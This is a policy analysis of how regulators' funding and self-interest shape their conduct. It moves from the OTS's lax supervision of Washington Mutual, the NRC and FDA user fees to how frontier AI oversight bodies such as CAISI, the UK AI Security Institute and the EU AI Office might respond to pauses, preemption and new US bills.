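The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), part of the US Treasury, regulated thrifts, which are lenders that must keep most of their assets in mortgage lending. American banks can choose their main regulator by choosing their charter. Before 2011, a lender could be a national bank under the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a thrift under the OTS, or a state-chartered bank. Lenders paid fees to the regulator they chose, so the OTS lost income when a lender left. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved from the OCC to the OTS in March 2007.

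Washington Mutual (WaMu), the largest thrift, paid the OTS at least $30 million a year from 2003 to 2008, or 12 to 15% of the agency's revenue, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a 2011 report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

OTS examiners identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at WaMu between 2004 and 2008, including weak lending standards and high error rates. But the agency took no enforcement action until 2008, when it took only two, both informal and nonpublic. The Treasury's inspector general, Eric Thorson, testified at an April 2010 hearing of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that the OTS regional director had approved a version of the first action that WaMu itself had written (hearing record, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, 2010).

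The OTS also relied on WaMu for information. It tracked other thrifts' responses to its findings in its own system but used WaMu's system for WaMu's responses. Inspectors general later couldn't determine what had happened to about 50 of the findings. In 2005 WaMu's investigators found fraudulent information in 83% of the loans they reviewed from one California office and 58% of those from another, but nobody told the OTS. When the bank investigated again and wrote a report in 2008, it at first resisted handing the report over, claiming legal privilege.

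WaMu's data also influenced OTS policy. In 2006, federal bank regulators were drafting joint guidance on risky mortgages, including option ARMs, which let borrowers pay so little each month that their debt could grow. The OTS argued for looser standards than other regulators wanted and supported its case with figures from WaMu. After the guidance came out that October, the OTS gave its thrifts extra time to comply. WaMu had estimated that full compliance could cut its option ARM lending by a third, and its chief risk officer advised waiting until the bank had to act.

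### Keeping the deposit insurer out

WaMu had a second federal overseer, the FDIC, which insured its deposits and so had a direct interest in whether it failed. The OTS and the FDIC had worked together at the bank for years, but in January 2006 a senior OTS official told colleagues to allow "absolutely no FDIC participation" in examinations of thrifts with the two best ratings. WaMu had the second-best rating. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the OTS made an exception for WaMu's scheduled examination that year but later refused an FDIC request to take part in another.

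When WaMu moved to a new headquarters in the summer of 2006, the OTS gave the FDIC's examiner no desk there and cut off access to a shared library of bank documents. Restoring both took about four months. In April 2007 the OTS also refused to let the FDIC check WaMu's loan files against the new mortgage guidance.

A 2002 agreement between the regulators made these refusals easier. It required the FDIC to show the OTS that WaMu posed a heightened risk before carrying out its own examination. The FDIC's inspector general, Jon Rymer, called this logic circular, because the FDIC needed access to WaMu's information to find out how risky the bank was.

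The argument grew worse as WaMu lost money. In July 2008 the FDIC urged the OTS to make the bank raise another $5 billion in capital, but the OTS refused. On 1 August Bair, the FDIC's chairman, suggested lowering WaMu's rating to 4 on a scale where 5 is worst. The OTS director, John Reich, replied that this would be "a big error". When Bair proposed asking discreetly whether anyone would buy the bank, Reich told her that the FDIC was behaving like "some sort of super-regulator".

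The FDIC lowered WaMu's rating on its own authority on 18 September, and the OTS agreed the same day. A week later the OTS closed the bank, which had $307 billion in assets, in the largest bank failure in American history. JPMorgan Chase bought it for about $1.9 billion, which spared the FDIC's insurance fund a loss that the FDIC estimated could have reached $41.5 billion. The fund held only about $45 billion at the time.

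The day after WaMu failed, Reich defended having several federal bank regulators, although he had spent two years keeping another regulator out of WaMu. "We make each other better agencies," he said in American Banker's *Wamu Vanishes, So May OTS and the Thrift Charter*. In 2009 John Bowman, the acting director, urged Congress to keep the thrift charter. The Dodd-Frank Act abolished the OTS anyway and required the OCC to absorb its operations by July 2011, as HousingWire reported.

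The OTS therefore resisted both its own abolition and another agency's review of the firm that paid it the most. Dependence on the firms it regulated predicts both, but so does Downs's theory that agencies defend their territory. The ban on joint examinations also covered every highly rated thrift, including many that paid the OTS very little.

### How much did WaMu's fees matter?

The evidence about the OTS's motives is weaker than the evidence about its conduct. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded only that it was "possible" that the OTS had supervised WaMu less strictly because the bank was important to its budget and it feared the bank would switch regulators. The subcommittee's report quotes no official saying so. James Vanasek, a former chief risk officer at WaMu, wondered whether the OTS would have continued to exist if WaMu had failed, which is a question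 about whether the agency would have had enough to supervise as much as about its funding.

Fee dependence alone doesn't obviously lead to lax supervision, because an agency loses a bank's fees when the bank fails as well as when it leaves. Suppose a bank pays F a year in fees. Strict enforcement raises the chance that the bank leaves by x, and lax enforcement raises the chance that it fails by y. The expected loss of annual fees is xF if the agency is strict and yF if it is lax.

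Suppose a bank pays its agency $30 million in fees (F), and the chance of losing them is 10% if the agency is strict (x) and 5% if it is lax (y). These probabilities are invented, since nobody knows the real ones. Strictness then costs the agency an expected $3 million and laxity $1.5 million, so an agency that cares only about fees will be lax. If the bank can't leave, x is zero and strictness costs nothing, so the same agency should be strict. In practice, strict rules can also drive a firm out of business, so x may be above zero even when the firm has no other regulator to turn to.

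The calculation also leaves out the harm that a bank's failure can do to the agency. WaMu's collapse helped end the OTS, so a far-sighted director should have cared about it much more than one year's fees. The OTS seems to have underestimated the danger. In 2005 its chief examiner at WaMu wrote that it was hard to justify more than "constantly nagging" the bank, because the bank had not suffered losses. Under the agency's own handbook, profits did not excuse high risks.

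The FDIC made some of the same mistakes, although it had much more to lose from a failure. It supported WaMu's good rating throughout 2007. It had its own enforcement powers but considered them too cumbersome to use. Thorson, who was reviewing other failures of banks and thrifts supervised by the OCC and the OTS, said slow enforcement was "not unique to WaMu" or to the OTS.

The OTS was also lenient towards IndyMac, a thrift about a tenth of WaMu's size. Two months before IndyMac collapsed, the regional director who approved WaMu's draft let the smaller thrift improperly backdate a capital contribution. So WaMu's share of the OTS's budget can't fully explain the agency's leniency. IndyMac could also have changed its charter, so the freedom to leave the OTS could still have mattered.

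### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

Reactor owners pay for most of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which wrote the Part 53 licensing rule, but they can't choose another safety regulator. The 2019 law that required Part 53 also required the NRC to recover nearly all of its budget from fees, except for certain activities that Congress excluded. In fiscal year 2025 the NRC's budget was about $944 million, and fees covered about 85% of it. Congress still decides each year how much the NRC may spend, so the agency can't increase its budget by collecting more fees.

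Licence holders pay the NRC an annual fee of more than $5 million for each operating reactor, plus hourly charges for work on that reactor's licence. The NRC sets the annual fee by dividing the cost of its general work on operating reactors equally among them, so each closure leaves fewer fees to cover that cost.

If that work costs $500 million and there are 100 reactors, each pays $5 million. If 12 close and the NRC doesn't shrink, each of the other 88 must pay about $5.7 million. But the 2019 law generally caps the annual fee at its 2015 level plus inflation. With a cap of $5 million, the 88 reactors pay $440 million and the NRC has to cut $60 million in spending. The commission can waive the cap for a year if it thinks the cap may compromise safety.

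Owners shut 13 reactors between 2013 and 2022, and the NRC's staff fell from nearly 4,000 in 2010 to about 2,900 in 2021. The closures explain only part of the decline. The NRC had hired many people to review an expected wave of applications for new reactors, and companies withdrew or suspended most of those applications.

A reactor owner can still leave by closing the plant. In June 2013 Southern California Edison retired its two reactors at San Onofre, which had been offline since January 2012 with damaged steam generators. The company cited uncertainty about whether and when the NRC would let it restart one of them. The NRC's caution probably contributed to the loss of two fee-paying reactors, and a strict regulator that depends on fees would sometimes have to accept such losses.

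The NRC has also been lenient. In 2001 its staff drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio by the end of the year for a safety inspection, but the agency let it run until mid-February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had delayed the shutdown largely to limit the owner's financial losses. The delay looks more like sympathy for the industry than fear for the NRC's budget, since a few weeks' shutdown would barely have affected the fees.

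There is also evidence that a fee-funded agency can give up payers without resisting. Federal law lets states take over the licensing of most radioactive materials used in medicine and industry, and about 40 states have done so. Each time, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission loses those users' fees, yet it has helped states prepare and has signed the agreements. However, the law gives it little choice once a state's programme meets the standard, and it still regulates reactors, which are the core of its work.

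### The Food and Drug Administration

Drug companies have paid the FDA to review their products since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. In recent years fees have covered about two-thirds of the agency's spending on human drugs and nearly half of its total budget. In fiscal year 2026 the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million, and companies also paid annual fees for drugs already on the market. The FDA keeps the application fee whether or not it approves the drug.

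A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States has to go through the FDA. Published fees suggest that no single company pays as large a share of the FDA's drug-review budget as Washington Mutual paid of the Office of Thrift Supervision's budget. Drug companies get their influence by negotiating together. The law authorizing these fees expires every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates performance goals with industry groups. The agency also consults patients and the public, and Congress has to pass the new law.

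Most of the goals concern speed. Under the current agreement, which runs until September 2027, the FDA aims to decide 90% of standard applications for new kinds of drug within ten months of accepting them for review, and 90% of priority ones within six. The goals don't specify how many drugs the agency should approve, but a reviewer with doubts near the deadline must settle them quickly, turn the application down for now, or miss the goal.

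The fees also affected which work the FDA could do. For the first ten years, the law didn't let the agency spend them on monitoring drug safety after approval. Congress relaxed this limit in 2002 and removed most of what remained in 2007. An agency can therefore become faster at the work firms pay for while remaining short of staff for work that protects the public from the same products.

The FDA has good reason to oppose a reform that would end its negotiated user fees, unless Congress guaranteed the same money from taxes. If Congress let the user-fee law lapse, the agency would have to lay off many reviewers, and its leaders have warned of this when renewals ran late. Depending on the fees gives those leaders a common interest with the industry, even while they are rejecting some of its drugs.

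### What studies of fee funding have found

The clearest effect of the FDA's fees is on capacity. A 2002 GAO report found that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001, as the agency hired more reviewers. In 2003, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that the amount of funding for staff influenced review times more than its source did, which suggests that extra tax funding could have had much the same effect.

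Faster reviews might still let more dangerous drugs through. The GAO found that companies later withdrew, for safety reasons, about 3.1% of new drugs from the eight years before the fees began and 3.5% from the eight years after. Withdrawals are so rare that this difference could easily be chance. The comparison could also miss harms that led to a new warning instead of a withdrawal.

Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that quicker access to drugs had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that any extra safety problems had taken no more than 56,000. Their estimate depends heavily on how much patients benefited from getting the drugs earlier.

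Researchers worry more about the deadlines than about the fees. In 2008 Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely than drugs approved at other times to have serious safety problems later. After FDA staff challenged the data, the researchers corrected some errors and still found a link, though a weaker one. Difficult applications may take longer and so bunch up before the deadline, which could explain the link, but the study suggests how fees could change decisions. The harm would come from the deadlines, which Congress could also attach to tax funding.

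Banks can change regulators by switching charters. Marcelo Rezende found in 2014 that banks tended to receive better supervisory ratings after switching, even allowing for their financial condition. This fits the idea that regulators compete for banks by being lenient, but a bank may also switch because its old regulator had rated it unfairly.

In 2014, Roni Kisin and Asaf Manela used jumps in the fee rates that bank regulators charged as banks grew. They found evidence that regulators were more lenient toward banks whose fees mattered more to them. This is some of the most direct evidence against fee funding, but it comes from a system in which banks could take their fees to another regulator.

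Sumit Agarwal and colleagues studied state-chartered banks that state and federal supervisors took turns examining on a fixed timetable, so a bank couldn't choose which would examine it next. Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners. State supervisors rely largely on fees from these banks, while the federal ones didn't charge them for examinations. The researchers attributed the gap mainly to the states' greater concern for local economies rather than to fees, and partly to differences in resources. They found no support for the theory that examiners were lenient in the hope of jobs at banks.

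Unlike tax funding, fees also partly protect an agency from budget disputes. During the federal shutdown in the autumn of 2025, the FDA kept reviewing many drugs with fees it had already collected, but it couldn't accept new applications that required a fee until Congress passed a funding bill. This protection also makes it harder for legislators to discipline an agency through its budget, which was one of the main limits on drift in the earlier model.

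### Fees, concentration or the freedom to leave

Comparing the agencies helps to separate the possible causes, although they regulate very different things.

| Agency | Do firms pay? | Does one firm pay a large share? | Can a firm choose another regulator? | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTS | Yes | Yes, WaMu paid 12–15% | Yes | Rarely enforced its findings at WaMu |
| OCC | Yes | Large banks pay much more than small ones | Yes | Stricter than the OTS, according to WaMu's risk officers, but took no public action against Countrywide |
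| FDIC, as insurer | Yes, through premiums | Large banks pay much more than small ones | No, an insured bank can't choose another federal insurer | More worried about WaMu than the OTS was, but slow to act |
| NRC | Yes | No, about 94 reactors share the main cost | No | Mixed; cautious at San Onofre and lenient at Davis-Besse |
| FDA, drug review | Yes | No, but firms negotiate together | No | Faster reviews; disputed effects on safety |

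Industry fees in themselves seem the least likely cause of weak regulation. All five agencies get money from industry, and the FDA studies show clear benefits from fees but uncertain harms. Relying heavily on one large payer made the OTS more vulnerable, but its leniency towards IndyMac suggests that it would have been a weak regulator anyway.

The freedom to leave is the more plausible cause of harm. It lets a firm punish a strict regulator by switching to another instead of going out of business, and the threat is greater from a large firm because the agency would lose more in fees. But the OCC faced the same temptation to be lenient and seems to have resisted it better, so the freedom to leave doesn't make leniency inevitable. Congress evidently saw a danger too, because the Dodd-Frank Act restricted charter switches by banks under serious enforcement orders.

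Barring firms from switching regulators wouldn't make an agency more willing to let legislators move those firms to another regulator. The agency would keep collecting the firms' fees until Congress moved them, and would then lose both the fees and the work of regulating them. An agency with a narrower remit would have less work left after that.

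## What the authority of frontier AI oversight bodies rests on

The bodies that oversee frontier AI differ widely in what they could lose if legislators moved, merged or halted their oversight work. Taxpayers fund most of them, some have no legal powers, and for at least one, AI is a tiny part of the job. Only a few companies train the most capable AI models, but that does not necessarily make every body that oversees them especially vulnerable to such changes.

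### The testing institutes in Washington and London

The US government tests frontier models at a small centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. The Biden administration set up the centre as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and more recently the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

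No statute lists the duties of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). As Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* explains, neither federal officials nor developers are legally obliged to listen to it. The White House could therefore sideline it in 2026 without asking Congress.

The centre can't compel a developer to hand over a model either, so it relies on voluntary agreements. In May 2026 it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and it was already working with OpenAI and Anthropic. Any of these five firms could stop cooperating. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards so that evaluators can see what a model can do.

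Published figures for the centre's budget differ. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British counterpart's budget. Transformer reports about $15 million for 2026 and a British budget almost six times as large.

Most of the disagreement comes from a loan. Congress appropriated $10 million to the centre for fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The centre also borrowed $10 million, to spend over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading agencies' technology. Adding half of the loan to the appropriation gives $15 million. *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, calls the whole $15 million an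 appropriation, which seems to count the loan as appropriated money.

The ratios then imply roughly similar budgets for the UK institute, at $80 million (eight times $10 million) and $90 million (six times $15 million). The institute has put its funding at £66 million a year, which is in the same range at recent exchange rates. The $10 million figure is the better guide to what the US centre can count on, because the loan will run out.

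The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Ministers created it in 2023 without a statute, and they could reorganise or close it in the same way. It has more than three times as many staff as the US centre but, like the centre, it tests models by agreement and has no regulatory powers.

Even so, the UK institute seems to get good access. Transformer points out that OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT 5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that the institute found, and none that the US centre found. This is only rough evidence, since a developer can choose which findings to publish.

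Most of the developers whose models the UK institute tests are American. If the United States paused frontier training, the institute would have much less to test, and British ministers would have had no say in the decision.

### Bodies with legal powers

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, which set it up in 2024. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose AI models, and the office does that work. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

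The EU budget funds the AI Office. The Commission charges very large online platforms a fee for supervising them under the Digital Services Act, but the AI Act imposes no similar fee on model developers.

The AI Act's strictest duties for these models apply to those that pose "systemic risk", which the act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. That threshold is a tenth of the one in the main American laws, so it covers more developers, probably a dozen or more. The office also issues guidance on the rest of the AI Act and promotes the use of AI in Europe, so it would still have plenty of work if nobody trained another frontier model.

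Three US states, California, New York and Illinois, have passed frontier AI laws. The first was California's SB 53, in September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and requires their developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks if they have more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act follows the same approach, and both laws require developers to report safety incidents to state officials (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

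Under California's SB 53, frontier AI developers send their reports to the Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general enforces the law. Both rely on the state budget because the law charges developers no fee. The emergency office mostly deals with wildfires, earthquakes and floods, so losing this job would hardly affect it.

New York is creating an office to oversee frontier AI inside its Department of Financial Services, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). The department recovers most of its costs by charging the banks and insurers it supervises, so large AI developers will probably pay for the new office in a similar way. If so, the office will depend on a few developers for both its money and its work, unlike the other bodies described here.

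Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of whether developers comply with its safeguards. The audits start in 2028. Private auditors will presumably do much of the checking, and state officials will read the results. More states may follow. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

The table shows the position in late 2026. The numbers of firms are estimates, except for the US centre's.

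| Body | Legal basis | Money | Source of information | Firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US centre (CAISSI) | No statute | $10 million appropriation, plus a temporary loan | Voluntary agreements | Five main developers |
| UK AI Security Institute | Ministers' decision | Taxes, about $80–90 million | Voluntary agreements | A handful, mostly American |
| EU AI Office | Commission decision and the AI Act | EU budget | Legal power to demand documents and test models | A dozen or more |
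| California Office of Emergency Services | SB 53 | State budget | Mandatory incident reports | About ten or fewer |
| New York's new office | RAISE Act | Probably charges on large developers | Mandatory disclosures and incident reports | About ten or fewer |
| Illinois officials | SB 315 | Probably the state budget | Mandatory incident reports, and audits from 2028 | About ten or fewer |

### The Great American AI Act

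In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have given the US centre most of what it lacks. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office, the draft would establish the centre by statute and have the commerce secretary appoint its director. It would authorise $100 million a year for 2027–2029. It would also let the centre pay technical experts above the usual civil service scale and charge fees to large developers and their auditors.

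The centre would license private auditors, called independent verification organisations. Each developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire one and give it access to company materials. The auditor would report to the centre on whether the developer's safety framework was good enough and whether the developer followed it. The centre could revoke the licence of an auditor that lost its independence or used obsolete methods.

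Auditors could refer violations to the US attorney general. But a developer wouldn't have to follow its auditor's recommendations, as Transformer notes, so the scheme would do more to produce information than to control developers.

The draft would also preempt for three years state laws aimed specifically at the development of AI models. States could still regulate how people use AI and apply general laws, such as civil rights or consumer privacy laws. Trahan's office describes the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", meaning that national versions would replace them. State attorneys general could enforce the national versions and choose to receive the audit reports.

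It is unclear how long the national rules would last. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that the transparency and audit duties would expire after three years, along with preemption, but the official summary gives an expiry date only for preemption. If the duties did expire, the centre would lose most of its new work.

### The bills that followed

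Obernolte and Trahan split the draft into 11 bills instead of introducing it as one (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A single bill could have gone to as many as eight House committees. The bills assigned to the House Science Committee cleared it over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

One of these, H.R. 9363, would write the centre into law. The committee approved it unanimously in late June, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. The bill authorises only $20 million a year, because House rules bar an introduced bill from exceeding a ceiling that the Appropriations Committee sets. Obernolte told a hearing that the centre needed closer to $100 million. Congress would still have to appropriate even the $20 million. The bill also orders a study of moving the centre out of NIST.

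The safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, which the House received in July. The act would give most of the regulatory powers to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. According to *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, the under secretary would write the rules, receive incident reports and license the auditors. The summary gives the centre no role. The centre might still become the under secretary's testing staff, but it would not get the powers that the June draft would have given it.

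The commerce secretary could also suspend or restrict a developer's work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days, and the secretary could renew a final order only after a new finding. The bill would also take authority away from the rest of the government, because no other federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds.

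Besides the federal floor for state laws, Trahan's November outline would create an Office of AI Security within Commerce and let officials order developers to fix inadequate safeguards. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January, but any bill will still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Crowell & Moring expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

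Some rival proposals would put a different regulator in charge. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes H.R. 9917, which would let the Homeland Security Department order the most powerful systems slowed or shut down after an incident. Senator Marsha Blackburn's office has published a plan that would have frontier developers report to the same department and would preempt state laws on catastrophic risk. Representative Pramila Jayapal wants AI companies to hold federal charters that they must renew every ten years, and she wants government facilities to test high-risk systems before release.

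The choice of regulator also affects congressional committees. The FRONTIER Act is before Energy and Commerce, and H.R. 9917 is before Homeland Security. Each committee would probably prefer a regulator that answers to it, as the agriculture committees have preferred a separate CFTC. Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a select panel on AI to protect their jurisdictions.

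### What each reform would do to each body

The next table applies the theories of agency self-interest to the facts above. Its entries are inferences, and the bodies may not behave as their interests suggest. A "single project" means that a government takes over frontier development or merges the leading developers' work into one programme under its direction.

| Reform | US centre | UK institute | EU AI Office | State offices |
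|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause on frontier training | Loses new models to test; gains if it verifies the pause | The same, even if only the US pauses | Small loss, since released models and other duties remain | New York's office has less to review; California's barely notices |
| Higher thresholds | No direct effect while access is voluntary | No direct effect | Fewer developers to supervise | Fewer developers, and fewer to share any charges in New York |
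| Lower thresholds | No direct effect while access is voluntary | No direct effect | More developers, perhaps too many for its staff | More developers, and more to share any charges in New York |
| Federal preemption of state law | Gains if it becomes the national regulator | Little effect | Little effect | New York's office could lose its purpose; attorneys general may keep a role |
| Private auditors | Gains if it licenses them; may lose hands-on testing | May lose some testing if Britain copies the idea | Gets more information and keeps its powers | Less checking to do |
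| Transfer to security agencies | Loses the work unless its staff move too | Smaller change, since it already works with them | Unlikely, because national security belongs to member states | Lose information that becomes classified |
| Single project | Becomes the project's tester or loses its purpose | Depends on whether the project shares access | Can't oversee a foreign project that offers nothing in the EU | Can't regulate a federal project |

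The effect of thresholds depends on who can change them. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the under secretary raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but the clause includes no power to lower them. As computing gets cheaper, more developers will pass 10^26 operations, so the under secretary's jurisdiction would grow without anyone deciding to expand it. Raising the threshold could limit that jurisdiction to the developers that matter. But better training methods may let someone build a dangerous model below the threshold, and the under secretary would then have to ask Congress for a wider remit, which would look like a bid for more power even if the request was justified.

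Preemption could divide officials within one state. If federal law replaced the RAISE Act, New York's new office might have nothing left to do. The state's attorney general could still enforce the federal rules under both the June draft and the original FRONTIER Act, and has hundreds of other laws to enforce. The attorney general would therefore probably object less strongly than the office.

Using private auditors could divide the US centre in a similar way. Its technical staff test models, which makes testing the critical task in Wilson's sense, and they may not like handing it to contractors. Its senior officials would set policy for a new industry, the kind of work Dunleavy expects them to want. The centre would also rely less on developers' goodwill, because auditors would have a legal right to the information it now has to request.

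Some lawmakers have considered moving the centre from the Commerce Department to the Energy, War or State Department, according to Transformer, partly because Commerce's mission of promoting economic growth could conflict with safety. Energy also has supercomputers and national security expertise. The move might give the centre's evaluators more computing power and better access to secrets, but they would probably publish less. Carpenter's theory suggests that this would matter to people whose reputation rests on published research.

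A single project would change the relationship between developer and overseer most, because both would work for the same government. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear reactors until the mid-1970s. Critics thought it neglected safety, and Congress split it up and created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An AI testing centre inside a government project could have excellent access and still find it hard to tell its superiors to stop.

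### An example: how a pause affects one office's budget

A hypothetical AI office has a budget of $40 million. It reviews 14 new models a year and charges $2 million for each, which brings in $28 million, or 70% of its budget. Taxpayers provide the rest. Legislators propose a one-year pause on training frontier models.

If no new models arrived for review, the pause would cost the office $28 million. It would have to lay off most of its reviewers and might struggle to rehire them when training resumed. The head of the office might think the pause was wise but would still have a strong reason to argue against it.

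If seven developers each paid a flat levy of $4 million a year instead, the office would still get $28 million from industry, and the pause would cost it nothing at first. But if two developers gave up frontier AI during a long pause, the office would lose $8 million a year unless legislators raised the levy on the others. The remaining developers might also ask why they were paying for an office with nothing new to review.

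Legislators could also require the office to verify the pause by inspecting data centres and checking how developers use their chips, and give it $20 million to do so.

| Main source of income | Budget before the pause | Budget during the pause | Budget if it also verifies the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee for each model | $40 million | $12 million | $32 million |
| Flat annual levy | $40 million | $40 million | $60 million |

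The same pause could therefore cost the office $28 million or bring it an extra $20 million, depending on how legislators draft the law. If the office charged fees for each model, it would need to earn $28 million from verification to break even.

An office that gets $20 million to verify a pause has a reason to prolong it, while one funded by fees for each model has a reason to end it early. Legislators should consider these incentives when they ask either office whether it is safe to resume training.

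The office's staff may not share its financial interest. People who are good at testing models aren't necessarily good at inspecting data centres, so the reviewers could oppose a pause that would enlarge the office. If legislators assigned the verification to the office without extra funding, it would gain jurisdiction but have to do more work on the same budget. Downs would expect some officials to welcome that, while Wilson would expect more reluctance.

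The summary of the Great American AI Act's fee authority doesn't specify whether developers would pay for each model or each year. Auditors' income would be steadier under the draft, because developers would have to hire them every six months whether or not they had released anything new. The US centre currently depends on neither kind of fee. A pause would not automatically cut its appropriation, but Congress might question whether the evaluators still had enough to test to justify the funding.

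### Could a new regulator entrench itself?

Critics of AI regulation worry that a new regulator would be hard to correct. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, a 2023 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Matthew Barnett argued that a pause meant to be temporary could last indefinitely. The same year, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn argued on the forum LessWrong that regulation would probably target the wrong dangers and draw effort away from useful safety work. If both are right, mistakes in an early law could remain in force after the reasons for passing it no longer apply.

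The current bills would create groups with a reason to defend such a law. Licensed auditors would get much of their income from the rule that developers must hire them. Large developers might also defend the law. Rebecca Kern, a reporter who covers the bills, told Broadband Breakfast that Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the New York and Illinois laws, and that federal rules based on those laws would meet less resistance from industry. Companies that already comply may come to value rules that are harder for newer rivals to meet, as established airlines valued the Civil Aeronautics Board.

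Federal preemption could make mistakes harder to notice. Cheap flights within single states helped discredit the Civil Aeronautics Board, but nobody could make that kind of comparison if one federal standard displaced every state's frontier AI law. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objects to even a temporary freeze. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he told a panel covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). But the tech industry reasonably objects that differing state rules are costly, especially for small firms.

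Others think the present danger is a regulator too weak to resist pressure. The US centre has no statutory basis, little money and no power over developers, so it could hardly entrench itself. Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that officials could alter or mute its findings to suit the industry. Transformer argues that writing the centre into law would protect it from political influence and help it attract talent.

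Lewis's figures on agency survival are somewhat reassuring to people who worry about entrenchment. But a terminated agency's work usually passes to another one, so a bad rule could easily stay in force after the agency that wrote it is gone. The type of rule therefore matters at least as much as the type of agency. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. An unnecessary disclosure duty mostly wastes time, while a mistaken technical standard could stop developers from adopting safer methods.

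The two sides disagree partly because a statute, a secure income and a director whom the president can't easily dismiss would help a regulator resist both improper pressure and justified reform. Whether to provide these protections depends on which mistake is more likely, leaving the regulator open to improper pressure or enabling it to block a justified reform, and on which would do more harm before someone corrected it.

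In late 2026, weakness is clearly a more immediate problem for the US centre than entrenchment. The evidence of weakness is direct, whereas the case for entrenchment is a forecast about a regulator that Congress hasn't created. The forecast still matters to whoever drafts the law, because Congress would find it easier to withhold a power now than to remove it later. The risk of entrenchment also varies by proposal. Doubling the centre's testing budget would be easy to reverse, but licensing private auditors would create an industry with a financial interest in keeping the rules.

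## How AI oversight bodies and other regulators have responded so far

In 2026 the White House cut back the public role of the US government's AI testing centre without asking Congress. Congress considered blocking state AI laws in 2025 and 2026, and the European Union rewrote parts of its AI Act. State officials and European data protection authorities openly criticised these plans, but the centre's own view is much harder to establish.

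### The US testing centre, April to November 2026

The centre had already been through a milder change in June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". According to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*, its main role stayed more or less the same. It would keep testing models, work with companies on voluntary standards and act as industry's main contact in government.

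A year later, the administration itself cited national security as its reason for restricting the centre. The Wall Street Journal reported the first part of the story in June 2026, in an article that also appeared in Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. In April a former Anthropic researcher became director, and within days the White House asked him to resign. Some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic. His replacement resigned after a few months.

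White House officials also told the centre to take down its May announcement of new testing agreements while they finished an executive order on AI.

Hindustan Times describes the order, which President Trump signed shortly before the June article, as a win for National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Both wanted security to count for more when the government evaluates models. A national security memo the White House published the same week mentions security officials in its section on AI threats but not the centre. Cairncross and other officials then told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the administration carried out the order, though it could still test models and advise other agencies.

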